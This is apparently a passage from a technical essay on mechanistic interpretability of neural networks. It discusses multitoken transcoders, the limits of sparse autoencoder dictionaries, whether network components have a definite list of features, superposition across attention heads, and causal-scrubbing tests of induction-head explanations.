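The same idea applies to attention if several heads in a layer can together move one kind of information. *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, tests whether features need more than one head.

A multitoken transcoder is a model trained to predict an attention layer's output from its input. It first computes feature values at each token, much as a sparse autoencoder does. It then moves each feature to other tokens using the feature's own attention pattern, and turns the moved features into an output. Each feature's attention pattern is a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's real heads, and the weights show how much each head contributes to the feature. Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model.

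For comparison, they trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to predict the output equally well. Its features were also harder to interpret, and more of them connected tokens with no obvious relation. The unrestricted version should have some advantage, since its features can also use a single head. But the advantage was large, and the single-head features looked worse too, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that attention features spread over heads. Jermyn and colleagues call it a moderate update in favour of this idea.

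The researchers also found signs that features are spread across layers. To reach the same error, a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on two layers needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on the layers separately. However, the researchers chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, so the two may have more in common than most pairs of layers. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary.

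If functions do spread in this way, the behaviours researchers list for a single head may be parts of larger functions. Individual heads still matter, though. Features for continuing repeated sequences relied mostly on heads already known as induction heads, and several of these features drew on those heads in nearly identical proportions.

Transcoders of this kind also leave half of attention unexplained. They use the real heads' attention patterns, so they can show what information moves and between which tokens, but not why the heads attend there. Jermyn and colleagues tried to break the attention patterns down into features. In almost every version, nearly all of the contribution came from about a thousand features for repeated sequences. They had not found a version that had simple features and reproduced the patterns accurately without using too many features at once.

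### What the reconstruction leaves out

One objection to dictionaries is that they don't fully reproduce the layer. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations in a one-layer model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that it gets from its neurons. An autoencoder with 131,072 features preserved 94.5 percent, but it had 256 times as many features as there are neurons. Bricken and colleagues expect each further gain to require more and more features.

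The 79 percent for the dictionary reflects a weaker kind of explanation than the 76.9 percent for copy suppression in L10H7, though the figures are similar. In the L10H7 test, researchers used a rule that can be stated in one sentence to choose which parts of the head's output to keep, whereas the dictionary test used the exact values of all the features, whether or not anyone had understood them. A fairer test would be to predict each feature's value from its description and rebuild the activations from those predictions. Bricken and colleagues estimated in 2023 that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

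The dictionaries also missed some features. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. They estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working features. The reconstruction may still contain the information, since a combination of features such as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" can identify New York City without a dedicated feature. But a list of the dictionary's features would then leave out some of the concepts the model represents.

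### Features that split

A more serious problem is that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, while the dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, though at first it seemed to follow no rule. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature for San Francisco became two in the medium dictionary and eleven in the largest.

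Bricken and colleagues suspect that features split in larger dictionaries because the model has many closely related features pointing in similar directions. A small dictionary would then summarise each cluster and a larger one would show its members, so they don't consider the splitting a failure. The base64 case supports them, because the split revealed a distinction nobody had thought to look for. If they are right, the size of a dictionary sets its level of detail, like the scale of a map, and no size is wrong.

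This defence works for understanding a layer, but it complicates claims about single neurons. A neuron's percentages can change when a feature splits, as they did for the made-up neuron, so we would have to name both the dictionary and the data to say that a neuron is 75 percent one feature.

Larger dictionaries can also combine features instead of splitting them. In the three-feature layer, suppose at most two features are present at a time, each with value 1. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is w₁ + w₂, which equals −w₃ and also has length 1. An autoencoder with six units can therefore use the three original directions for single features and their opposites for pairs. With suitable biases, it reconstructs every input exactly with one active unit. A three-unit dictionary of the original features would need two active units for each pair, so the sparsity penalty favours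 the six-unit dictionary, even though the layer was built from three features.

The two dictionaries then decompose the activations of individual neurons differently. When features 1 and 2 are present, the first neuron has an activation of 1/2. In the three-feature dictionary, this is 1 from feature 1 minus 1/2 from feature 2, while in the six-feature dictionary it is 1/2 from a single unit for the pair. Both decompositions are exact, and the activation is not evidence for one over the other.

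### Dictionaries that disagree

Something similar seems to happen in language models. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some could replace features that the smaller dictionary already had, while others added information it lacked. But the larger dictionaries didn't consist of basic units either, because a second autoencoder trained on the directions in a dictionary broke many of them down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, became a combination of features for scientists, Germany and famous people. It's therefore not clear that a dictionary of any size can avoid both leaving features out and containing compounds.

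Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models that differed only in their random starting points, and compared the dictionaries of features learned from each. Both dictionaries had a feature for Arabic script, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. For a typical feature, the correlation with its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. These results suggest that many features aren't accidents of one training run, but they don't show that the two dictionaries contain the same features. Some of the mismatch could come from differences between the models themselves.

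A sparse autoencoder can score well on standard evaluations without having found the model's own directions. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who trained sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. Some researchers also doubt that a model has a definite set of directions to find.

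### Activations or output

A layer's activations may also not be the right thing to decompose. A layer of neurons affects the rest of the model only through what it adds to the residual stream. Because the layer is wider than the stream, many differences between activations are lost in its output. For example, if two neurons write to the stream with identical weights, only the sum of their activations matters. Activations of (2, 0) and (0, 2) then have the same effect, but an autoencoder trained on the activations still has to distinguish them. Some of its features may therefore describe differences that have no effect on the rest of the model.

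Odd features can also be easier to understand from their effects on the output. One feature in the one-layer model responds mainly to "the" in mathematical text, and also to words like "special" and "this". These inputs form a strange category, but the feature raises the scores of words such as "denominator", so it is probably active wherever a mathematical noun phrase is likely to continue. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in their model can be described both by what activates it and by which tokens it promotes. In a deeper model, it is harder to determine which tokens a feature promotes, because most layers affect the output partly through later layers.

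Transcoders avoid the problem by learning to predict a layer's output from its input, and other methods decompose the weights instead of the activations. A transcoder can ignore differences that have no effect, but it may also reach the right output by a different calculation from the model's. It may be the better tool for finding out what a layer does, but because it replaces the neurons instead of reconstructing their activations, it has no equation for neuron j from which we could read the features that neuron is a mixture of.

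## The view that a component may have no definite list of features

Dividing a neuron's activation into percentages requires a list of features to divide it between. Sceptics doubt that there is always a correct list. The disagreements between dictionaries don't prove the sceptics right, because they could come from the way researchers train autoencoders. Most of the sceptics' arguments are about what a feature is, and some would apply even if a dictionary reconstructed every activation perfectly.

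### Directions with no meaning of their own

The strong feature hypothesis is that everything a network computes is represented by a direction, and that each direction has a meaning we can state without describing the rest of the network. If it is true, a large enough dictionary with a correct label for every direction would describe the network completely. A network could represent many things as directions, and have more directions than dimensions, without either claim being true.

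The claim about meaning could fail if a network contained something like a loop counter. Suppose a network repeats a step several times, and one direction records how many repetitions it has finished. Later layers use this count, but it doesn't match any property of the text, and the passages that activate the direction most strongly may look unrelated. Someone who examined a neuron on this direction would probably report several features where the network has one variable. Nobody is known to have found such a counter in a language model, but it would be surprising if every intermediate value in a long calculation had a clear meaning in terms of the input or output.

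A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. In small Pythia models, some autoencoder features mark whether a noun is singular or plural when the model handles relative clauses, but the text that most strongly activates these features suggests a narrower role. Their meaning seems to depend partly on the circuit using them, so a single label for all inputs could be misleading.

The other claim, that everything a network computes has a direction, could fail if some of the network's knowledge is tacit, in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense. A chess program that searches hundreds of moves ahead may prefer one move to another without storing the reasons anywhere. We could find a variable for the chosen move, but none for why it is better. If a neuron contributes to such behaviour, we could still measure how much it contributes by ablating it, but there would be no feature to attribute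 the contribution to.

The chess example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible, since language models don't run an explicit search of this kind. Even if other knowledge is tacit, the features for Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge still affect what their models predict. The argument matters more for claims of completeness, such as the claim that checking every feature means checking everything the network might do.

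### Two correct lists for one layer

Researchers often define features as the basic parts of the algorithm a network carries out, like the variables in a computer program. This definition gives a unique list of features only if there is a unique algorithm.

Suppose a layer represents red and blue cubes and eggs with two perpendicular directions. The colour direction has a value of 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the shape direction has a value of 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A neuron with a weight of √3 on colour and 1 on shape then has these activations before its ReLU:

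| Object | Activation | Share of squared weight if each object is a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cube | 2.73 | 47% |
| Blue egg | 0.73 | 3% |
| Red cube | −0.73 | 3% |
| Red egg | −2.73 | 47% |

If the features are colour and shape, colour accounts for 75 percent of the neuron's squared weight and shape for 25 percent. But we could equally treat the four kinds of object as four features, whose weights on the neuron are the four activations. Blue cube and red egg then each account for 47 percent of the squared weight. Both lists reproduce every activation exactly, so we can't determine which is correct by measuring the neuron more precisely.

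Listing colours and shapes separately gives a shorter list than listing every kind of coloured object, and the difference grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes make 20 properties but 100 kinds of object. A sparse autoencoder may still learn the objects, because each image then needs one active unit instead of two. In the extreme case, it could learn a separate feature for every training example. Those features would reconstruct the data perfectly but would not explain it.

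How later layers use the activations may also help us choose between the two lists. If some later neurons respond only to colour and others only to shape, listing the two properties gives a simpler account of the network. If later neurons respond to particular combinations of colour and shape, listing the objects may be better. A network could do some of both, and then neither list would be the obvious choice.

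Even the longer list can be useful. If a network treats all blue cubes alike, and does the same for the other three kinds of object, a researcher can test four cases instead of every possible image. The percentages are then correct for that purpose, though they aren't the only correct ones for the neuron.

Even a tiny network's basic parts can be hard to identify. Researchers have explained the neurons of one network for modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) in three ways. They first checked every input and concluded that the neurons multiply sines and cosines, but didn't explain how. Researchers later hypothesized that the neurons do this by taking the difference between two approximate squares. In the most recent account, the neurons approximate a trigonometric integral. Each account explained more than the one before, so this history is better evidence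 that the right description is hard to find than that none exists.

### Looking for the right number of features

If a network has a definite list of features, the list has a definite length, which may show up in the data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) proposed a test for this, though the researchers said they didn't really know what a feature is. The test defines features as the simplest way to split a layer's activations into a dictionary of directions and a record of how strongly each direction is active on each input. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it can make the record sparser and therefore shorter.

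The researchers tried this on artificial data made by projecting sparse features into 32 dimensions. They plotted the reconstruction error against the total information in the dictionary and the record. The curve changed direction sharply when the dictionary had the same number of features as the data. They thought finding this pattern in a real network would be significant evidence for real features.

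Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a search for a similar sign in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The researchers hoped to find an "elbow", a point after which extra features reduce the error much less, but they didn't. To get a low error, they needed either about as many features as there were images, or many active features per image. The features often looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit, and they raised the score of the correct digit. This suggests that the features are related to how the network works, but they could also just be clusters of similar images.

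These networks had only 16 to 64 neurons per layer, so they may be a poor guide to larger ones. A missing elbow could also mean that features come at many levels of detail, as feature splitting suggests. The researchers left open whether features are real parts of the network or "just a pragmatically useful abstraction".

### Are dog heads and car fronts one thing to the network?

A more radical argument is that the separate features in a mixture may exist only in our description. Suppose a neuron responds to both dog heads and car fronts, which never appear together in the training images, and responding to both causes no mistakes. The sceptic concludes that the network represents them as a single concept that we have no word for. On this view, describing the neuron as half dog head and half car front is like describing a detector of siblings as half brother and half sister.

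The obvious reply is that one neuron can respond identically to two things that the network still treats differently later. InceptionV1 has separate labels for dogs and cars, so its later layers must be able to distinguish them, presumably by combining several neurons.

The information that separates two features can come from outside the layer's neurons. The 2024 update from Anthropic reports a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to three unrelated kinds of text, "it's", "and/" and phrases such as "many of". No other active neuron distinguished them. The model still made reasonable predictions for each kind, because its output also depends on the part of the residual stream that bypasses the neurons. A researcher who looked only at the layer's neurons could have wrongly concluded that the model treated all three the same.

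The researchers then trained a model without this bypass, so that its predictions depended only on the neurons. In this model, one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", with no other neuron active. The model predicted words such as "was" and "had" after a weak activation and "acy" after a strong one, so the strength of the activation was enough to tell the two apart.

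A model with an ordinary output layer can use one neuron's activation to predict a different next token for each of several features. Suppose the activation x is 1, 2 or 3 for three different features, and the scores of their matching tokens are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. The scores are 1, 0 and −3 when x is 1, then 2, 3 and 2 when x is 2, and 3, 6 and 7 when x is 3. The matching token has the highest score each time. If we multiply all the scores by 100, the model becomes almost certain of the right token.

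These examples suggest a test for whether a network distinguishes two features. We can choose inputs that contain different features but give the neuron the same activation, and check whether the network ever processes them differently because of which feature is present. Sometimes it doesn't. In Bricken and colleagues' example with a single on-off neuron and four features, the model makes the same prediction for both features that make the neuron fire. These two features are separate in the data, but the sceptic is right that the model doesn't distinguish them.

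The argument therefore fails as a general claim about mixed neurons. But the parts of the network that distinguish the features are often outside the neuron, and in that case we have to study them before we can say that the neuron is 75 percent one feature.

### An apparent mixture of rules

Researchers can also start with the wrong list of features and see a mixture where there is a simpler algorithm. This seems to have happened with a toy model that Anthropic presented in May 2023 as an example of superposition across attention heads.

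The model had to learn rules called skip-trigrams. For example, if 0 appeared earlier in the sequence, the next token should be 4 when the current token is 1, and 5 when the current token is 2. A head that attends back to 0 would write the same thing in both cases, because what a head writes depends only on the token it attends to. When there were more such rules than heads, the model seemed to spread each rule over at least two heads.

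Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can carry out a large number of these rules without any errors:

- One head always attends to the current token and raises the score of the token that would complete its rule, such as 4 after 1 or 5 after 2.
- The other head attends to 0 if it is present, and then writes nothing. If 0 is absent, it attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of what the first head wrote.

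The prediction therefore survives if 0 is present and is cancelled otherwise. Suppose there are 100 equally common rules. Someone who treats each rule as a feature would describe the cancelling head as a mixture of 100 features, 1 percent each, although it has one function that can be stated in a sentence. Trained models were less tidy, with each head handling some of the rules. Even so, the researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description.

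Other researchers then designed a different task to show superposition across heads. Each sequence contains two signal tokens from the numbers 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and the model has to identify which of the ten possible pairs is present. The trained models had two heads, and each head attended only to whichever signal token in the sequence was highest in its ranking. The ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1 for one head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the other.

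If the tokens are 3 and 4, the head that prefers 2 attends to 3. It does this only when 2 is absent, so it raises the scores of 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The other head attends to 4, which means 1 is absent, so it raises the scores of 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The correct pair, 3 and 4, is the only one whose score both heads raise.

A critic pointed out that one head is enough. It can attend equally to both signal tokens, and each token can add 2 points to every pair that contains it once and 3 points to the pair that contains it twice. If the tokens are 3 and 4, the correct pair gets 4 points, the pairs 3–3 and 4–4 get 3 each, and no other pair gets more than 2. If both tokens are 3, the pair 3–3 gets 6 points and no other pair gets more than 4. Attention averages these points instead of adding them, which halves all the scores but doesn't change their order.

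The critic also saw the original toy model as a warning to other researchers that what looks like superposition may be an algorithm nobody has understood yet, and that a one-layer attention model doesn't have to treat its task as a list of skip-trigrams. One of the designers of the pair task later agreed that they had used the word "superposition" too loosely. But the simple solution needs a head that can carry at least four numbers per token. Two heads that carried only one number each still solved the task perfectly, so they must have used a different method. The trained models also tended to use their more complicated method even when the simple one was available. The critic had shown that the task doesn't require superposition, but not how the trained heads worked.

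In January 2024, Anthropic reported a toy model that was a more convincing example of superposition. The researchers created five attention features and trained a model to combine them into two heads. The features formed a geometric arrangement much like those in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. This shows that separate attention features can share heads, but the researchers had put the features there themselves. The multitoken transcoders of Jermyn and colleagues combine attention patterns in the same way, so their evidence for features spread over several heads also depends on the assumption that attention consists of features.

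These toy models are a good reason to distrust a mixture when someone chose the list of features in advance. They are weaker evidence for scepticism in general, because a definite algorithm replaced the list of skip-trigrams. Someone who thinks patient work can establish a component's main function could cite the same case.

### Many explanations for one network

The most direct test of whether explanations are unique uses networks small enough to check every candidate. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations using the standards interpretability researchers already apply.

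They first looked for circuits that still give the right answer for every input when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. For each circuit, they then tried to label every neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels each, or about 45,500 in total.

A neuron can have more than one valid label because a logic gate is either on or off, while an activation can take many values. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count only 0 as off, and AND if we count only 2 as on. Sometimes the rest of the network rules out one of these labels. If a second neuron computes AND and the output is the first activation minus twice the second, the output is XOR. Labelling both neurons AND then fails, because the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) would have the same labels but different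 outputs. In the trained networks, many labels passed this kind of check.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like their intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. They found a total of 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so causal tests don't guarantee a unique explanation either.

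Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less unused space. Language models perform many tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to leave only one.

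These results are the best evidence for the sceptical view, though part of the ambiguity comes from allowing only logic gates as labels. Describing the neuron above as adding its inputs avoids the choice between AND and OR. Méloux and colleagues restricted the labels deliberately, so that competing explanations would have the same form. Allowing more kinds of label might remove some of the conflicts, but it would also add new candidate explanations.

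Language models are too large for this kind of complete search, so most of the evidence from them concerns circuits rather than the meaning of single components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) claims to prove that a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap, and attributes this to superposition. A large model has so many connections that different subsets can add up to almost the same output. If the right answer scores far enough above the others, the small differences don't change the prediction.

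Different circuits may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits differed, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared were enough for at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The study didn't test features inside a component, so the results can't show whether a single neuron or head has one correct description.

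Other studies found more important differences. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models. Different subsets were often sufficient to produce the same answer when the model was unsure, but less often when it was confident. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activations with ones from other inputs.

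*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons for finding several explanations of the same behaviour. The data may fit several explanations equally well, which leaves it unclear which is right. Or the network may have several mechanisms that each produce the behaviour, in which case more than one explanation can be right. For example, if either of two neurons is enough for the correct answer, there are two valid one-neuron circuits. Removing each neuron separately and then both together would show that each can substitute for the other, and "either neuron is enough" would be a single, accurate explanation.

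More experiments can't remove the ambiguity that comes from how much detail we want. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler model whose outputs differ from the circuit's by no more than a set amount. By this definition, every circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, and changing the level of detail can produce others. A neuron can therefore have several accurate descriptions that don't conflict, just as we can describe the same layer by its colours and shapes or by its four kinds of object.

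## Whether an unexplained remainder is a second feature or a poor description

Suppose a researcher describes a neuron as a golden retriever detector, and golden retrievers account for 75 percent of its summed activation. The other 25 percent could come from an unrelated second feature. But Chris Olah points out that such a neuron might instead detect U-shaped floppy ears, which several breeds of dog have. The neuron would then detect a single feature, and the researcher's description of it would be wrong.

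We can't tell from the size of the remainder whether it reflects a second feature or a poor description. If it consists of beagles and spaniels, "floppy ears" covers all of it, much as "semantic copy suppression" covers the related words that L10H7 suppresses. If it consists of car doors, no better description of ears will cover it. Some of the remainder may also be measurement error, for example from mislabelled pictures.

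Making a description longer doesn't necessarily make it better. "Golden retrievers, beagles and spaniels" fits the same pictures as "floppy ears", but it doesn't predict whether the neuron will activate for a basset hound. "Floppy ears" predicts that it will. It also predicts that the neuron won't activate for a golden retriever whose ears are out of view, which the original description got wrong.

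### Two definitions of an induction head

Olah's example comes from an argument about induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head raises the score of B, a pattern written as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For example, a model may split "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". When a text that has mentioned Mr. Dursley reaches "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to the earlier "ley" and copies it.

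Elhage, Nanda and colleagues worked out how this happens in a model with two layers of attention heads and no neurons. It takes two heads:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "ley" then also contains the information that "urs" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "urs", with this information at every earlier position. It attends to the position where they match and raises the score of the token there.

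Such circuits are much harder to trace in large models that also have neurons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head is unlikely to be just copying words that would plausibly come next.

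A head can meet the behavioural definition of an induction head without using the circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads that use positions instead. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

A more serious objection is that we can learn little about what a head does in general from its behaviour on random tokens. Random text has no grammar, topic or meaning, so repeating earlier sequences is almost the only way to predict it. A head that does something more complicated on ordinary text may simply copy on random text. In GPT-2 Small, for example, four heads that rank in the top 10 percent for both prefix matching and copying have different roles in the sentences about John and Mary. Two copy the name to the output, while the other two supply information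 that heads in between use to select the name.

Induction scores can also leave a head's role unclear. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes heads with intermediate scores (between 0.15 and 0.45) as sensitive to earlier patterns but not copying them perfectly.

Olsson and colleagues found similar complications themselves. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens and also helped translate between English, French and German. It attended to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next, even when the word order differed. Another head scored 0.94 and could also match patterns. Given lines such as "April fish" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for its category, it put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right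 category.

They suggest two explanations. The heads may follow one general rule of finding something similar earlier in the text and continuing in the same way. Copying would then be the special case in which the earlier passage is identical, much as copying English can be seen as translating English into English. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads the token embeddings directly, and behave more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. Under the first explanation, "copies repeated sequences" was too narrow a description. Under the second, it is less clear whether to count one function or two.

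### Testing the standard circuit by swapping activations

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a method for testing explanations like the two-head circuit. It changes everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, and then checks whether the model gets worse:

1. The researchers write down which parts of the network matter, what each part computes and which inputs it uses.
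2. They run the model on one input, but replace each activation that supposedly doesn't matter with the same part's activation on a random other input.
3. They also replace the activations that do matter, but only with activations from inputs for which the explanation gives the same intermediate result. If a part supposedly checks whether a number is above 3, for example, they can swap a 5 for an 8.
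4. They repeat this from the output back to the input, and compare the model's average prediction error with the original error.

Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with ones from another input rather than set them to zero or to their average, because zero or average values can put the model in a state that never occurs otherwise. Activations from another input do occur normally, but they carry the wrong information for the current input.

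The researchers applied the method to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer, two of which looked like induction heads. They tested it on real text, but only on predictions that follow tokens after which induction is generally useful. The average prediction error was 0.160. When the outputs of both induction heads came from another text, it rose to 0.213. They scored each explanation by how much of this difference it recovers:

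share recovered = (0.213 − error after scrubbing) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The naive hypothesis was the standard circuit, which makes three claims about the induction heads. The query, which represents what a head should attend to, depends only on the current token. The keys, which the head compares with the query, depend only on the previous-token head. What the head copies depends only on the token it attends to. Together, these claims recovered 35 percent, which means an error of about 0.194.

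The researchers then improved the hypothesis in several steps. The table shows the share recovered when they tested each claim alone and all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Keys | Copied content | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Adds the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
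| Adds heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The largest gain came from the other heads in the first layer. Many heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation predictably, and the induction heads rely on the changed version. Using the last three tokens lets the heads match longer sequences, so both "D" and "urs" can count towards a match in "Mrs. Durs". The exceptions are cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, as in "I've", where it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

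### What the move from 35 to 89 percent means

These results could mean that the standard circuit is only one of several things the heads do. The heads use information from many more sources than the circuit includes, and the researchers think the heads probably do some things besides induction.

The results could also mean that the heads do one thing, and that the standard circuit is too narrow a description of it. Olah favours this reading. He says he always thought induction heads could match longer sequences, and that the two-head circuit was only the simplest way to build one. The additions in the table all concern how the heads find an earlier passage like the current one, and the heads still copy what came next, so none of the additions is an unrelated task. The researcher who had cited the results against Olah later agreed that they probably weren't about whether induction heads have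 several functions.

Olah's reading seems to explain the improvement from 35 to 89 percent better. But the experiment is a weak test of whether the heads have a second function, because it used only tokens after which induction is useful. A head could do something quite different after other tokens without lowering the score much. The share recovered falls when the test includes all tokens, but that alone doesn't show what the heads do after those other tokens.

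Measurement error also affected the original account. Olah says a bug in a software library he wrote led him and his colleagues to misunderstand the induction heads in their own two-layer models.

The percentages are hard to interpret. One of the researchers later said his biggest regret about the project was thinking he knew what they meant. For example, we can't divide the missing 65 percent among the three claims, because the claims lose 49, 21 and 10 percent when tested separately, which adds up to 80. The combined score of 35 percent is closer to the product of the separate scores, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36, and this is roughly true in every row of the table.

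A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. If a hypothesis allows every input to matter, the method has nothing to swap and the score is 100 percent. At one stage, the researchers got 91 percent by leaving several first-layer heads untouched. They moved on to the versions that scored 86 and 89 percent because these were more specific about what those heads do.

A wrong explanation can also leave no remainder. Suppose a model adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high, and the last number is always 1 or −1. To test the false claim that the model ignores the last number, scrubbing replaces that number with a random choice of 1 or −1. In a quarter of cases this makes the answer right, in another quarter it makes it 4 too high, and in the remaining half it changes nothing. The average error is still 2, so the claim recovers 100 percent. Looking at individual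 inputs would reveal the mistake.

However, scrubbing doesn't count pure interference as a remainder. When the neuron in the model by Scherlis and colleagues represents two features, its output contains the square of each feature and their product. If we leave this product unexplained, scrubbing replaces it with the product from another input. The expected squared error doesn't change, because the product was unrelated to the right answer. The 65 percent missing from the standard circuit is therefore unlikely to be only noise. It must include information that helps the model predict the next token.

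### Different strategies among induction heads

More recent work has found that induction heads differ in ways the standard description leaves out. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at where four heads in layer 15 attended. One head attended most to the most recent repetition, and another to the first. A third attended about equally to all of them, and the fourth did much the same but also attended to the surrounding tokens.

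They then scrambled the words in the third repetition, and the two heads that had attended to all repetitions almost stopped attending to it. In another test, the text contained three scrambled versions of the phrase, each repeated three times in mixed order. Most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the same version than to copies of the others, even though all three versions contained the same tokens.

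A head that matches several tokens in a row would behave like this, since scrambling leaves few longer matches. These results fit a single, broader description of induction, much like the one that improved the causal-scrubbing score. A complete description would also have to explain why one head prefers the first repetition and another the last, which these results don't. Saanum and Schulz also suggest that the heads learn from errors within the text, because one head began to favour the right version only after three repetitions. But the head had few matching passages to attend to at the start, which could produce the same change without learning. The evidence comes from attention patterns on variations of one phrase, and they don't report how the differences in attention affect the model's predictions.

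### Copying tokens and copying words

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference. They argue that language models copy text in two ways at once. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the standard description, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even one made of several tokens.

To find the concept heads, the researchers used words made of several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). They took a head's output just before the model repeated the word and inserted it into a prompt where the word hadn't appeared. They measured whether this raised the probability of "ax" after "w", because a head that had copied only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". To find the token heads, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the next one.

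In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked highly on both measures, and the two scores were not correlated. The two kinds of head also tended to attend to different tokens. When the next word was "windowpane", token heads attended to its first token and concept heads to its last, where models often store the meaning of a word.

Ablation separated the two groups further. In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads made the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Removing the token heads made it worse at copying nonsense, but not at the other tasks. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either group of heads can copy them. When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads and asked the model to repeat a sentence, it paraphrased instead, writing "many times" for "in many cases".

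The concept heads seem to copy meanings that don't belong to any one language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 concept heads as the model translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. They inserted these outputs into the model as it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese, and it wrote the Chinese word for "child".

This is strong evidence that "induction" covers at least two functions, but they are mostly in different heads, so it doesn't show that a single head has both. The separation is also incomplete. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads gave less clear results, and the separation was weaker with single-token words. In Llama-2-7b, head 11.2 had the third-highest score for copying tokens but also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a concept. Olah's question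 therefore remains open for head 11.2, which could have two functions or one that we haven't described well.

### Tests that could separate the two readings

One test is whether the behaviours use separate weights. Luger and colleagues found signs of this in Haiku 3.5's line-width head but not in its answer-selection head. For head 11.2, researchers could remove the information about preceding tokens from the keys and check whether the head still attends to the ends of words. If it does, the two behaviours rely at least partly on different inputs.

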